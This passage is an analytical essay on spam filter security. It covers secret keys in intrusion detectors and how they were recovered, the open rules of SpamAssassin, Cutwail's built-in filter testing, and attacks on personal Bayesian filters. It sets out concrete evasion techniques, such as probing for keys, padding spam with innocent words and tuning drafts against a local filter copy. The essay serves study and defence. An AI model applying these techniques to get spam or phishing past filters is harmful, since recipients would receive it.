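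Using a secret subset of features changes the filter more, but makes it less accurate. Suppose the provider drops one of the five words at random. Without "meeting", the spammer's good word has no effect, and the filter blocks his message at 5.6. Without "invoice", the message gets through as before. Without any one of the other three, even his original draft scores 4.6 or less and gets through. Retraining after the draw would recover some of the lost accuracy, and a filter with 290,000 features can do without many more of them. But a new key protects the provider only if the new filter classifies some messages differently from the old one, and both filters must still classify most mail correctly. A cipher doesn't have this constraint, because a small change to its key can change the whole output without any loss to its users.

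### Keyed detectors and how attackers recovered their keys

Mrdovic and Perunicic looked for a key that would not harm accuracy, and found one in a detector that protects web servers. The detector splits requests into words at delimiters, such as spaces and slashes, and stores the words that occur in normal traffic. It scores a new packet by the percentage of its words that are not in the store. An attacker who knows the delimiters can pad his attack with familiar words, just as a spammer adds good words. Mrdovic and Perunicic therefore made the set of delimiters the key. With "e", "t" and the space as delimiters, for example, "free meeting" becomes "fr", "m" and "ing".

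They trained three versions on the same traffic and tested each on 15 attacks. The table shows scores for the attack that came closest to passing, judged by its highest-scoring packet.

| Delimiters | Words learned | Score of the least conspicuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen to suit web traffic | about 33,000 | 65 |
| 20 drawn at random | almost 42,000 | 55 |
| 15 drawn at random | almost 50,000 | 66 |

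In 2010 Mrdovic and Drazenovic presented KIDS, an intrusion detection system in which both the learned model and the score depend on a key. In a small test, the random keys reduced accuracy very little. Most normal packets scored below 10 in all three versions, so a threshold of 20 caught every attack with few false alarms.

The 2008 detector's key is a random choice of 20 delimiters from 119 character codes. There are more than 10²² possible keys, too many to try, but an attacker can test one character at a time. Suppose an ordinary request contains 40 words, all familiar to the detector. The attacker adds 20 groups of three nonsense letters and puts the character he is testing after each group, 80 characters in all. If that character is not a delimiter, the nonsense runs together, and the detector, which limits words to 16 characters, splits it into five new words. Five new words among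 45 give a score of 11, and the request passes. If the character is a delimiter, there are 20 new words among 60, which gives a score of 33 and raises an alarm. The attacker needs about 119 such tests to find the whole key, plus a few more to find nonsense letters that are not delimiters themselves.

Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) recovered the key of KIDS in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*. For both kinds of attacker they considered, this was extremely simple and took only a small number of queries, as long as the attacker could send requests of his choosing and get feedback on them. They concluded that KIDS did not have the security its designers claimed. An attacker who has recovered the key is in the same position as if the owner had published it.

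A secret can even leave the defender worse off. Anagram is a detector that looks for unfamiliar short sequences of characters, and its randomized version divides each packet according to a secret mask and scores the parts separately. *Randomized anagram revisited* reports that an attacker who can send chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask, and that evasion is then easier than with no mask. In the attack, as Pastrana Portillo (2014) describes it in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, the attacker constructs a packet that is nearly anomalous, then uses it to find where the parts begin and end. Lowd and Meek's search for good words also starts from a message close to the boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

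The same pattern appears outside detection. Backup systems split files into chunks, and the chunk lengths can reveal something about a file even if the system encrypts it. Many operators tried to prevent this by mixing a secret key into the splitting, but *Breaking and Fixing Content-Defined Chunking* (2025) presents efficient attacks that recover the keys of such schemes.

These results are a bigger problem for spam filters than for network detectors. Someone attacking a network often can't tell whether he has set off an alarm, but a spammer can see from a test mailbox whether each message got through. A secret key can still be useful if the provider changes it often enough. If a spammer needs 119 tests to recover the key and the provider changes it after every 50, he never recovers all of it, provided that the earlier tests reveal little about the new key. With weights, they reveal a lot,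 as the "meeting" example showed.

### Features that never affect the verdict

The delimiters leaked because each one affected some verdict. A provider can keep some features secret by using them only to watch for attacks, since spammers can't discover a feature by sending test messages if it doesn't affect delivery.

Suppose the provider runs a second, silent filter that uses only a message's links and sending time, while the five words alone decide delivery. The spammer adds "meeting", scores 4.8 and reaches the inbox, but the silent filter still rates the message as spam. One such disagreement is weak evidence of an attack, but if several thousand messages in an hour pass the first filter and fail the second, somebody has probably found a way through, and the provider can retrain.

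In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue for hiding the importance of some of a classifier's features so that its owner can notice an attack and recover from it. They judge a classifier on these abilities as well as on how hard it is to evade. Their simulated attacker knows nothing about the classifier's internals and has to probe it. To detect attacks, they train 50 linear classifiers, each on half of the features, and measure how much of the incoming data falls where these classifiers are undecided. They tested this on stored data sets, including an artificial one with ten informative features, so it is uncertain how often such an alarm would go off in a mail service whose legitimate mail also changes from week to week.

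The tripwire uses features withheld from the ordinary filter, which would be more accurate with them. Once the provider blocks the messages that the tripwire flags, those features affect delivery, and the spammer can find them by testing. The provider can keep them hidden by retraining the ordinary filter on the new spam instead, but by then the flagged messages have already been delivered.

### When secrecy hurts the filter's owner

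Honest senders adjust their mail too. A shop that finds its newsletter in the junk folder will rewrite it, and if the rules are secret it has to guess what to change. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much such guesses can harm the owner of a classifier. Its main example is a bank that approves or refuses loans.

In the model they build on, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person gains 1 from a favourable decision and loses 1 from an unfavourable one. Changing the decision is therefore worth 2, and a refused applicant makes the cheapest change that would get her approved if it costs less than that. A bank that expects this can set its bar higher, so that only applicants who deserve a loan can afford to reach it. Hardt and colleagues assumed that everyone knows the classifier, f. Ghalme and colleagues suppose that the bank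 keeps it secret, and that people respond to their own estimate of it, f̂, which they form from the decisions other people have received. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where the first term is the bank's error rate when people respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real classifier. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

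A small error in senders' estimate of a secret threshold can have a large effect. Suppose lowering a message's score takes enough effort that no sender lowers one by 2 points or more. Honest newsletters score below 6, and spam scores 6 or more. A provider that expects senders to adjust announces a threshold of 4. Senders lower every newsletter between 4 and 6 to just under 4, and it arrives. Spammers don't adjust, because they would have to lower their scores by more than 2 points. Now suppose the provider keeps the threshold secret and senders estimate it at 4.2. They lower their newsletters to just under 4.2, and the filter blocks every newsletter that started between 4 and 6, even though the estimate was nearly right, since few messages originally scored between 4 and 4.2. If senders had guessed 3.8, almost all of their newsletters would have arrived.

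Ghalme and colleagues call the cases whose outcome changes in this way the enlargement set. Secrecy turns some of these cases from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the price of opacity is the share of the first kind minus the share of the second. The second share can't be larger than the published classifier's error rate, because the published classifier gets all of those cases wrong. So if the published filter would misjudge 3% of mail, and secrecy changes the outcome for more than 6%, secrecy must increase the number of errors.

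Secrecy can also reduce a classifier's errors, since the people who misjudge it may be the ones it ought to refuse. But Ghalme and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier and a normally distributed population, secrecy can increase errors by a very large amount. In their experiments with a large set of loan requests, the increase was often substantial. Secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer decisions to learn from.

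The case for secrecy is stronger for mail than for loans. Most legitimate mail is personal, and its writers don't adjust it to any filter. Spammers are among those who do, and the provider wants them to guess wrong. The comparison also assumes a filter designed for people who know its rules. Publishing an ordinary filter would show spammers which words make a message look legitimate, without any testing on their part.

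Spammers may well guess a filter's secret rules better than honest senders do. A spammer routinely tests drafts, while a shop that sends one newsletter a month sees few verdicts and may not know to look for them. Secrecy then misleads the shop more than the spammer, which is one reason senders ask providers to disclose their rules. Ghalme and colleagues attribute the problem to what the classifier's owner doesn't know, because a bank that hides its classifier can no longer tell how people will respond to it. If the bank can predict what people will guess about the classifier, it can again choose one that allows for their responses. A mail provider could learn something about spammers' guesses from the drafts that reach suspected test accounts, but this would tell it very little about what the shop believes.

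## The case for publishing the rules

SpamAssassin's developers publish the program, its rules and its scores, so a spammer can run the whole filter on his own computer and see exactly how it scores his draft. The developers accept this because they think that publishing makes the rules better, that most spammers will not or cannot use what they learn, and that quick updates protect a filter more than secrecy does.

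### How the project writes, scores and distributes rules

A SpamAssassin rule is a line or two of plain text. One of Apache SpamAssassin's public rule files contains this one:

`body END_FUTURE_EMAILS /\bend future emails\b/i`

The word "body" makes the program search the text of the message for the phrase between the slashes, and the final "i" makes the search ignore capitalization. A separate line gives the rule a score of 0.50. Other rules check headers, links or raw HTML, and some combine the results of several simpler rules. For example, a message from a free mail service with a document or PDF attached gets an extra point if it asks the recipient to review or download the attachment.

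The scores come mostly from real mail. Volunteers sort their own mail into spam and legitimate mail, run the rules over it, and send the project logs of the results. A program then calculates scores that fit the logs. Before version 3.3 came out, Togami (2009), in *NOTICE*, asked users for logs of their legitimate mail to improve the default rules' scores. Hardin (2026), in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, describes the current version of the program, which runs every night. It produces four sets of scores, one for each combination of using or not using network tests (look-ups in online databases) and the naive Bayes filter. It calculates only the two sets without Bayes and copies them for sites that use Bayes. It does not calculate a set from fewer than 100,000 legitimate messages.

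SpamAssassin's rules once arrived only with a new release of the program. Now a nightly job selects which rules to publish based on how accurate each was the day before, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend*. It leaves out any that fail a syntax check or that their authors have marked as not for publication. The project copies the new package to its mirror servers and announces it through DNS, the internet's directory of names, as described in Apache SpamAssassin's *Disable sa-update auto updates publication*. Each site runs Apache SpamAssassin's *sa-update*, a program that downloads the package and checks its digital signature. One hosting product, described in Danami's *Rule Updates*, runs it at 3 a.m. every night by default. A new rule can therefore reach a mail server within a few days.

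### What a local copy gives the spammer

In the version 3.3 list mentioned earlier, mentions of a replica watch and a money-back guarantee together score 5.007. A spammer who runs that draft through his own copy of the filter sees the total, the names of both rules and the points for each. He removes the guarantee, runs the draft again and sees 3.775. Two runs are enough because he sees exact scores, and a spammer who reads the rule files may need none. For example, the rule quoted above matches "end future emails", so he can write "stop future emails" instead.

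Honest senders test their mail in the same way. The blog post *the funny rules of spamassassin in 2023* (2023) shows a test suite that runs a web service's account emails through a local copy of SpamAssassin and checks the full report, down to the line "0.0 points, 5.0 required". Consultants at RSM, who send simulated phishing mail to test their clients, reported that Proton Mail flagged anything with a SpamAssassin score of 4.0 or higher, so they aimed to keep their message at 3.9 or less.

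### The project's reasons for publishing

Apache SpamAssassin's wiki page *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* concedes that publishing a rule warns spammers, "but only to a degree", and gives several reasons why the warning matters less than one might expect.

One argument for publishing rules is that they get better testing. An author who has only his own mail to test a rule on often misses weaknesses that other people find. A rule against the word "pills" might never match a programmer's legitimate mail, but it would soon match a pharmacist's. This is a good argument for a volunteer or a small company, but a weaker one for a large provider, which can test a secret rule on far more mail than SpamAssassin's volunteers have.

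Public review also missed at least one serious mistake. SpamAssassin versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5, released in 2007 and 2008, contained a rule that treated dates in 2010 or later as suspicious. Anyone could have read the rule before 1 January 2010, when Apache SpamAssassin warned its users that the rule was adding up to 3.6 points to most new mail. Five points were enough to mark a message as spam. The project sent out the correction through sa-update, so users did not have to wait for a new version of the program.

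According to the wiki, many spammers also pay no attention to the rules, though some do, "especially the more technically adept, such as the phishing gangs". Most spammers use spamware that somebody else wrote, and if a rule matches a quirk of that software, they cannot remove the quirk by rewording their messages. The developer has to notice the rule, change the program and release a new version, which customers then have to install. The wiki says this can take several months, and many spammers go on using old versions for years. One rule in Apache SpamAssassin's public files matches gibberish that a spam program put into forged "Received" headers, the lines in which mail servers record a message's route, and the person sending the spam may never have looked at them.

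Mason added that many spammers run pirated copies of spamware and cannot get updates. For the developers, constant changes are hard work and annoy their customers. But Wilton and Mason were discussing software that spammers ran themselves. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) describes a spam system that its makers sold as a service, with a single interface through which customers sent mail from many machines. The operator of such a service can fix a quirk for all customers at once, which shortens the delay Mason was counting on.

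Some rules match behaviour that spammers cannot easily give up. Someone who sends spam through hijacked home computers always risks having those computers' addresses listed on the Spamhaus XBL, a public list of such machines, and the wiki calls rules of this kind "effectively unevadable". Knowing the rule does not help the spammer much, so publishing it does little harm. But a secret filter can use the same list, so this is not a benefit of publication.

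The project's main example against secrecy is AOL's spam filter. Vipul's Razor, an open-source system, lets users share fingerprints of spam, short codes calculated from the text, so that everyone's filter can recognise a message one person has reported. After its release, spam began to contain "hash-busters", bits of random text that change the fingerprint. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that spammers were reacting to Razor and similar open systems. About a year later they saw the documentation for a piece of spamware, in which its makers said they had added the feature to get past AOL's secret system of the same kind. According to the project's wiki, spammers probably worked out how AOL's filter operated by trial and error, possibly with test accounts.

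The story shows that secrecy did not protect AOL permanently, but not how long the secret lasted or how much spam it stopped in that time. It also suggests that the size of the target attracted spammers more than the availability of the code did, since the open systems had always been easier to study.

Mason also gave reasons unrelated to spammers' habits. He argued that secrets get rediscovered. The project once realised that it had been matching about five different traits of a single spam program without connecting them. He also argued that openness brings in new people. After he gave a talk on spam forensics at a hacker conference in San Diego, he found that quite a few people were already investigating spam privately, and the project was missing out on what they knew. He compared the question to the dispute in network security over whether to publish vulnerabilities. He did not think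 secrecy was worthwhile for information that might improve filtering for a few months at a few sites.

He preferred to rely on faster updates. Lowd and Meek's success with frequent retraining partly supports him, because retraining does not depend on keeping the old filter secret.

### How long a published rule lasts

If spammers read the rules and react, a rule should stop catching spam soon after publication. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, Mason tested this on the rule MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS. It matches a particular format of MIME boundary, the string that separates the parts of an email, such as its plain text and its attachments. The sending software generates this string, and the recipient normally never sees it. The rule matched 17.4637% of the spam in the SpamAssassin project's collection and none of the legitimate mail.

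Bob Menschel contributed the rule through the public bug tracker on 15 May 2004. It reached the public code repository the next day and became an official rule on 20 May, when another developer speculated in a note about how long it would last. Ordinary users received it with version 3.0.0 in mid-September. Using mail from January 2004 to May 2005, Mason plotted the number of spam messages and the number that the rule caught in each two-hour period. The hits should have fallen from late May 2004 if spammers were watching the repository, or after September if they were watching releases.

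The rule stayed about equally effective during the four months in which it was public but unreleased. It declined a little more after the release, then trailed off very slowly, and was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005. Mason concluded that most spammers did not or could not quickly change the structure of their mail in response to SpamAssassin. He suspected that pirated spamware was one reason, and also thought that SpamAssassin was not a big target compared with AOL and its many customers.

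He chose the rule to show that some very successful rules can last a long time, so it is not evidence of what usually happens. He also gives no monthly percentages, and the slow decline may have had nothing to do with publication, since spammers could have moved to other software for their own reasons. The absence of a sudden drop is more informative, because it shows that at least one rule responsible for a large share of the spam caught survived for a year after it was published.

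The project's second case is the JODY rule, which matches the words "My Wife, Jody" and was part of SpamAssassin for many years. According to the wiki, spam with those words goes back to the 1990s and was still matching the rule when the page was written. The phrase comes from a type of chain-letter scam that people copy word for word. Someone who forwards such a letter probably doesn't know that a filter recognises it, and so differs from a spammer who rewrites his text every day. The project chose this example, too, to show that rules can last.

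A fairer test would follow every rule the project added in some period, including those that stopped working within days. Wilton did see rules become less effective after they were posted to a mailing list, but saw no such loss in rules that people could merely download. This is compatible with Mason's account, because Mason's rule became public through the bug tracker and the repository.

### The copy of SpamAssassin inside Cutwail

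The best evidence that spammers did test their mail against a local copy of a filter comes from Cutwail, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) examined 16 Cutwail servers, accessed in August 2010, 13 of which gave the infected computers their instructions. Customers who rented the botnet wrote their spam in a web interface, as a template with gaps that each infected computer filled in differently. Each of the 13 servers automatically ran every finished template through its own copy of SpamAssassin, and the customer could adjust the template until it passed.

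Customers therefore did not have to read the rules or install anything. One competent operator had done the work for all of them, which weakens the argument that spammers are too lazy or unskilled to use published rules. This also weakens Mason's view that SpamAssassin was not worth evading, although the operators may have used it only as a free stand-in for other filters.

Stone-Gross and colleagues say the test was meant to make campaigns more effective, but they do not measure whether it did or compare tested templates with untested ones. The servers recorded about 1.7 trillion delivery attempts, of which mail servers accepted 30.3%. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the failures and blocklists 16.9%. Only 3.5% of mail servers replied that they had flagged the content as spam. That figure could be low because the templates were well tuned, or because most servers accepted spam and then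 quietly moved it to a junk folder. They note that filters on the recipients' side probably reduced the real delivery rate to well below 30.3%.

They also found that on a private forum where spammers traded, addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for nearly half the price of others. They attribute this to those services' more sophisticated filters, which buyers apparently expected to block more of their mail. These providers kept their filters secret, but they also had much more mail to learn from and more staff, so the price difference does not show how much secrecy helped.

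### What a local copy leaves out

A spammer's own copy of the filter reproduces the public rules exactly, but it can't reproduce everything that goes into a recipient's score. Blocklists are the clearest example. Many of SpamAssassin's network tests depend on the address of the computer that sends the mail, and a test message on the controlling server doesn't come from the infected computer that will send the campaign. A spammer can check beforehand whether his computers are on the lists, as Cutwail's spammers regularly did, but he can't tell whether they will still be unlisted an hour later.

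| Time after an infected computer came online | Share on at least one blocklist |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.8% |
| 2 hours | 29.6% |
| 3 hours | 46.4% |
| 6 hours | 75.3% |
| about 18 hours | 90% |

Stone-Gross and colleagues took these figures from Cutwail's own records. If all the computers came online together and sent at a steady rate for six hours, interpolating from the table gives about two-fifths of the mail leaving from addresses that were already blacklisted. The test that the template passed would not have revealed this.

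Shared fingerprints work in a similar way. Unspam's *SpamAssassin Score Explained* points out that Razor, Pyzor and DCC, three databases of circulating spam, add points to mass-mailed text that others have reported, whatever it says. A new draft has no reports, so it passes the local test and gains points only after the mailing has begun. Links also add points if their domain is blocklisted after the test. Spammers can respond with hash-busters or with templates like Cutwail's, which gave each recipient a slightly different message.

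The Bayes filter learns from the mail of the site where it runs, so the spammer's copy has learned either nothing or the wrong things. Sites also differ in their settings. Any user can change a score by adding one line to a preferences file, and Apache SpamAssassin's wiki describes how to install rule sets from outside the project. Danami's product offers one such set, the McGrail Foundation's KAM rules, but leaves it off by default. A site can also write private rules, which add a secret part to the public filter.

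A spammer can allow for these unknowns by aiming for a lower score. If his draft scores 4.8 on his own copy of the filter, another 0.2 points will block it at a site with the default threshold. If he lowers the score to 1.0, the message will still get through with up to 3.9 points added by blocklists, fingerprints and local rules. This takes more changes to the text, and each may cost him some sales, but he can measure on his local copy exactly how much margin he has gained.

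### SpamAssassin and spam tools in 2025 and 2026

SpamAssassin is still in use, but relatively few people maintain it. Apache Software Foundation's *SpamAssassin* (2026), a collection of the project's reports to the foundation's board, describes the project's activity in June 2026 as "low to moderate". The project had 32 people with the right to change its code, and the newest had joined in March 2024. In May 2025 it began accepting proposed changes through GitHub in the hope of attracting more developers. Attackers often flood its server with traffic. Version 4.0.2 came out on 30 August 2025, and Debian's *spamassassin*, which tracks the program in Debian Linux, lists a release candidate for 4.0.3 from November 2026.

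The argument about speed depends on volunteers, who supply both the rules and the mail used to set the scores. In April 2026 the nightly calculation found only 66,682 legitimate messages for the set with network tests and stopped. The way the script was written meant that the other set wasn't calculated either, so no update went out, not even corrections to faulty rules. Hardin expected the system to recover within the week and proposed reusing the old scores whenever a calculation failed. Apache SpamAssassin's bug report *No rule updates since 2011-11-02* describes an earlier stall, in November 2011. During a stall the spammer's copy stays identical to the recipients' filters, so he can keep testing his mail against it until updates resume.

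Recent spam tools focus on the mail providers their recipients use. SpamGPT, described in Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025), sends test messages to mailboxes the attacker controls and checks whether they land in the inbox or the spam folder. TheMailer, on sale since March 2026, uses a language model to rewrite any message that lands in the spam folder and then tries again, according to TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*. It also prepares different versions for Gmail, Microsoft and other providers. Neither account mentions SpamAssassin.

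The InboxPrime AI tool comes closer to Cutwail's method. Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025) describes a built-in check that looks for suspicious keywords, excessive HTML and doubtful links before sending, and suggests corrections. Abnormal AI does not name the software behind the check, which could be SpamAssassin, a modified copy or the developer's own code, so there is no firm evidence that current criminal tools still use the open filter.

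Rewriting emails with language models may make it less important whether a filter's rules are public. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which such rewriting substantially reduced the accuracy of traditional detectors, including SpamAssassin as well as Gmail's filter and the commercial product Proofpoint, whose rules are secret.

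## The case for giving each user a different filter

A spammer who gets one test message past a shared filter can send it to every account behind that filter, whether the provider keeps the rules secret or publishes them. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed to end this by giving every user a filter that learns from that user's own mail. Each mail program would have two delete buttons, one for spam and one for everything else, and the filter would train on the sorted mail. He expected such filters to be more accurate, to follow each person's own idea of spam, and to be hard for spammers to tune their messages against. New users could start with a common seed filter, but a message adjusted to get past it might still be caught by filters that had since learned from different inboxes.

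In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham explained that giving each user a different filter slows spammers down, because they have no shared filter to copy to their desktops and test against. They have to send a test mailing for every change they make. Graham was pessimistic about filters that judge mail for a whole network, because spammers are good at getting past a fixed obstacle.

### How a personal filter learns and decides

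Graham's filter counts how often each word occurs in the user's spam (b) and in the user's legitimate mail (g). If there are B spam messages and G legitimate ones, the word's spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

The factor of 2 doubles the count of a word's uses in legitimate mail, which Graham found by trial and error to be a good way to avoid false positives. He caps both ratios at 1 and keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99. The filter ignores words it has seen only a few times and gives a word it has never seen a spam probability of 0.4.

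In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) works through an example without doubling the legitimate count. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones, its spam probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. With the doubling, it would be 0.943.

When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

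It blocks the message if P is above 0.9. As in other naive Bayes filters, the logarithm of the odds is a sum of word weights:

ln [P/(1 − P)] = Σ ln [pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]

The word "cash", with a spam probability of 0.971, has a weight of +3.5. The words that point most strongly to spam have a weight of +4.6, and those that point most strongly to legitimate mail have −4.6. The cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to a threshold of 2.2.

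Unlike a plain sum, the filter uses only the fifteen words furthest from neutral. Graham thought a filter that used every word would be easy to fool, because a spammer could outweigh his sales pitch with a lot of random text. With the limit, a neutral word such as "onion" never displaces "viagra", however many neutral words the spammer adds. He needs strongly innocent words, and Graham argued that these differ for each recipient, because they are the names of friends and family and the vocabulary of the recipient's work. Graham received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and no spam that did, so he called the word a kind of password for sending mail to him.

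Because these words count so strongly, a spammer who knows them can use them to get past the filter. Suppose a spam contains plenty of words at 0.99, and the spammer adds eight that are at 0.01 for this recipient. If those eight are among the fifteen words the filter scores, they outnumber the seven bad words left, and P comes out at 0.01. The protection therefore depends on the spammer being unable to learn or guess about eight such words.

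### One message and three recipients

In the earlier example, the spammer added "meeting" to his draft, which then scored 4.8 and reached his test account. With personal filters, the same four words score differently in other users' accounts.

| Recipient | Weight of "pills" | Weight of "meeting" | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first user | +3.0 | −0.8 | 4.8 | delivered |
| A user who rarely gets mail about meetings | +3.0 | −0.1 | 5.5 | blocked |
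| A user who gets pharmacy mail | +0.5 | −0.8 | 2.3 | delivered |

The second user's filter blocks the message even if the spammer also adds "invoice", which brings its score to 5.1. The spammer can't tell this from his own mailbox, because his test message arrived there.

The third user would have received the spam even without any tuning, since the original draft scores only 3.1 for her. She needs a lenient filter because her real mail is full of the same words, but that leniency also lets through spam about pills. Graham, a programmer, had the same trouble with his own filter, which kept letting through offers of contract programming from companies in Bulgaria.

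Personal filters have to block a tuned message for the great majority of people before they threaten the spammer's income. Graham cites a spammer who charged a flat $22,000 to mail his list of 250 million addresses, and calculates that the mailing would be worth $220 if filters cut responses by a factor of 100. He doubted that this would cover the spammer's costs. By the same arithmetic, mailing a message that passes half of all personal filters would still be worth $11,000.

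### Learning another person's words

In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, told a spam conference at MIT how he had attacked it. He later described the attack in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). He first added random words to a short spam without using any feedback, and only 0.04% of the messages got through.

Graham-Cumming then sent himself 10,000 copies of a spam, each with different random words added. Every copy contained a web bug, a remote image that the mail program fetches when someone opens the message, which lets the sender know it was opened. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added to it. This filter, which a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) called "evil", gradually learned which words helped a spam pass the first one.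 He ended with a small set of words that could get a spam through. At the rate of the test without feedback, only about four of the 10,000 messages would have got through, so a spammer learns little from each test at the start.

Two of the words that affected Graham-Cumming's filter were "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a mailing list for Python programmers, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. The words had no effect on Peters' own filter, and he gave this as a reason why personal filters are hard to beat. To find the words that work on one recipient, a spammer has to send that person thousands of messages and record which ones were opened.

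The experiment shows that one filter can learn which words defeat another, but also that those words may be useless against anybody else's filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu thought the method impractical against a single user but possibly useful against a large group that shares one filter.

The attack also fails without feedback. Graham-Cumming pointed out that a mail program defeats it by not loading remote images, and he advised against sending spammers any other feedback, such as non-delivery reports. Wittel and Wu add that a web bug shows only that something opened the message, not whether the filter had first put it in the junk folder. A spammer gets much better feedback from his own test account, but only about a filter that has learned from his own mail.

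There are easier ways to find a person's words. On the same mailing list, Skip Montanaro suggested that Graham-Cumming could have skipped the 10,000 messages and collected words from his own web pages and public posts. Programs that harvest email addresses already visit such pages. Graham-Cumming replied in *spam classification breaker* (2004) that he had tested this. About 40% of the uncommon words that appeared near his address online were "pure ham" (ham is slang for legitimate mail). He found the method less effective than his own but practical, and he also suggested searching the website whose name appears in the address.

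On Graham-Cumming's figure, a spammer who collected 20 uncommon words about someone would have about eight that the person's filter strongly favours, without sending any test messages. But Graham-Cumming had an unusually large public presence, and he tested only himself. A spammer could not collect such words about people who post nothing online.

Peters described an even simpler trick, which he had very rarely seen used. The spammer replies to something the recipient posted on a public mailing list and keeps the original subject and text, which almost certainly contain words the recipient's filter associates with legitimate mail. This takes more work than sending one message to millions of addresses. Peters also thought it was a poor way to sell, because people who open what looks like a reply and find an advertisement are more likely to be angry than to buy.

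### Words that are good for nearly everyone

A spammer can use words that look innocent to most people instead of personal ones. Wittel and Wu tested this on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained both with 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones from public collections. They then took a two-line advertisement for a spyware remover, which both filters caught, and added between 10 and 400 words to it. They drew the words either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, after removing some spammy ones, and made 1,000 versions at each length.

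CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also answer that it is unsure, did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: "legitimate" | Dictionary words: "unsure" | Common words: "legitimate" | Common words: "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 228 |
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

Adding a hundred common words to the spam got 94% of it classified as legitimate, although the words were not specific to any user. When Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the training mail, the figure fell only to about 74%.

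Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the messages in this test had very little header information. Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, so a real spam with suspicious headers would probably have needed more padding. Wittel and Wu's dictionary result also contradicts Graham-Cumming's finding that random words hardly ever work, and they suggest that the training mail or how the filters score messages might explain the difference.

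The arithmetic of adding words explains why common ones are dangerous. Suppose the spammer's draft scores 5.6 for everybody, so he has to lower it by more than 0.6. Each common word he adds has an average weight of −0.3 across all users, but the weight varies from user to user with a standard deviation of 0.3. A word that is good for some people and bad for others varies just as much, but averages zero. If weights follow a normal distribution and vary independently from word to word, the draft reaches these shares of users:

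| Words added | Common good words (average −0.3) | Words with no common tendency (average 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 99% | 25% |

When a spammer adds words that tend to count as good across users' filters, their average effect grows in proportion to the number of words, while the differences between users grow only with its square root. With enough of these words, the differences between personal filters hardly matter. If the words have no common tendency across filters, the spammer can't reach more than half of the users, no matter how many he adds.

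Graham's limit of fifteen words prevents much of this. A weight of −0.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.43, which is too close to neutral to be among the fifteen in most messages, so the spammer needs words that are strongly innocent for nearly everyone. Graham thought there were few of these, but one of his examples suggests otherwise.

In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham lists the fifteen words his filter used to judge a spam that it let through. The five most innocent were "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris". He says these words would be neutral for most people, so the message would probably not have got past the filter of someone who did not specialize in programming languages and have a good friend called Morris. But without those five words, "paul" and "graham", the other eight still total about −4.5, far below the threshold of 2.2. "Guarantee", "cgi" and "prices" count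 against the message, but "quite", "various", "managed" and "difficult" count strongly in its favour, and many people's legitimate mail contains these ordinary words. Someone else's filter would fill the seven empty places with other words from the message, which Graham doesn't list, so his prediction may still be right. He thought a filter that looked at pairs of words might have caught the message by phrases such as "setup fee".

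Stern, Mason and Shepherd, whose 2004 technical report Graham-Cumming summarizes, proposed a remedy for this problem. Because an attacker can guess that common words are in a person's vocabulary, a filter would move the probabilities of those words towards 0.5 and rely on the words peculiar to its user. They also wanted this change because, when spammers put common words into their mail, a filter that trains on that mail starts to treat the words as signs of spam. In two tests, the share of blocked mail that really was spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

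If the example filter ignored "meeting" as a common word, the spammer's message would score 5.6 again and the first user's filter would block it. The filter would also block a clinic's genuine message containing the same four words. A filter that uses only personal evidence loses some of the evidence that distinguishes genuine mail from spam.

Removing bad words from a message carries over from one person's filter to another's even more easily than adding good ones. In one month, four of about 1,750 spams got past Graham's filter. One of them was a few neutral sentences and a link to a homepage that turned out to be a pornographic advertisement. A spammer can write such a message without knowing anything about the recipient, because it contains very little that any filter would treat as evidence of spam. Graham expected it to earn less than an ordinary sales pitch. In August 2003 he also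 thought that spamware could not rewrite a pitch in less spammy language for its users, adding that "It would take AI to do that." TheMailer now does this with a language model.

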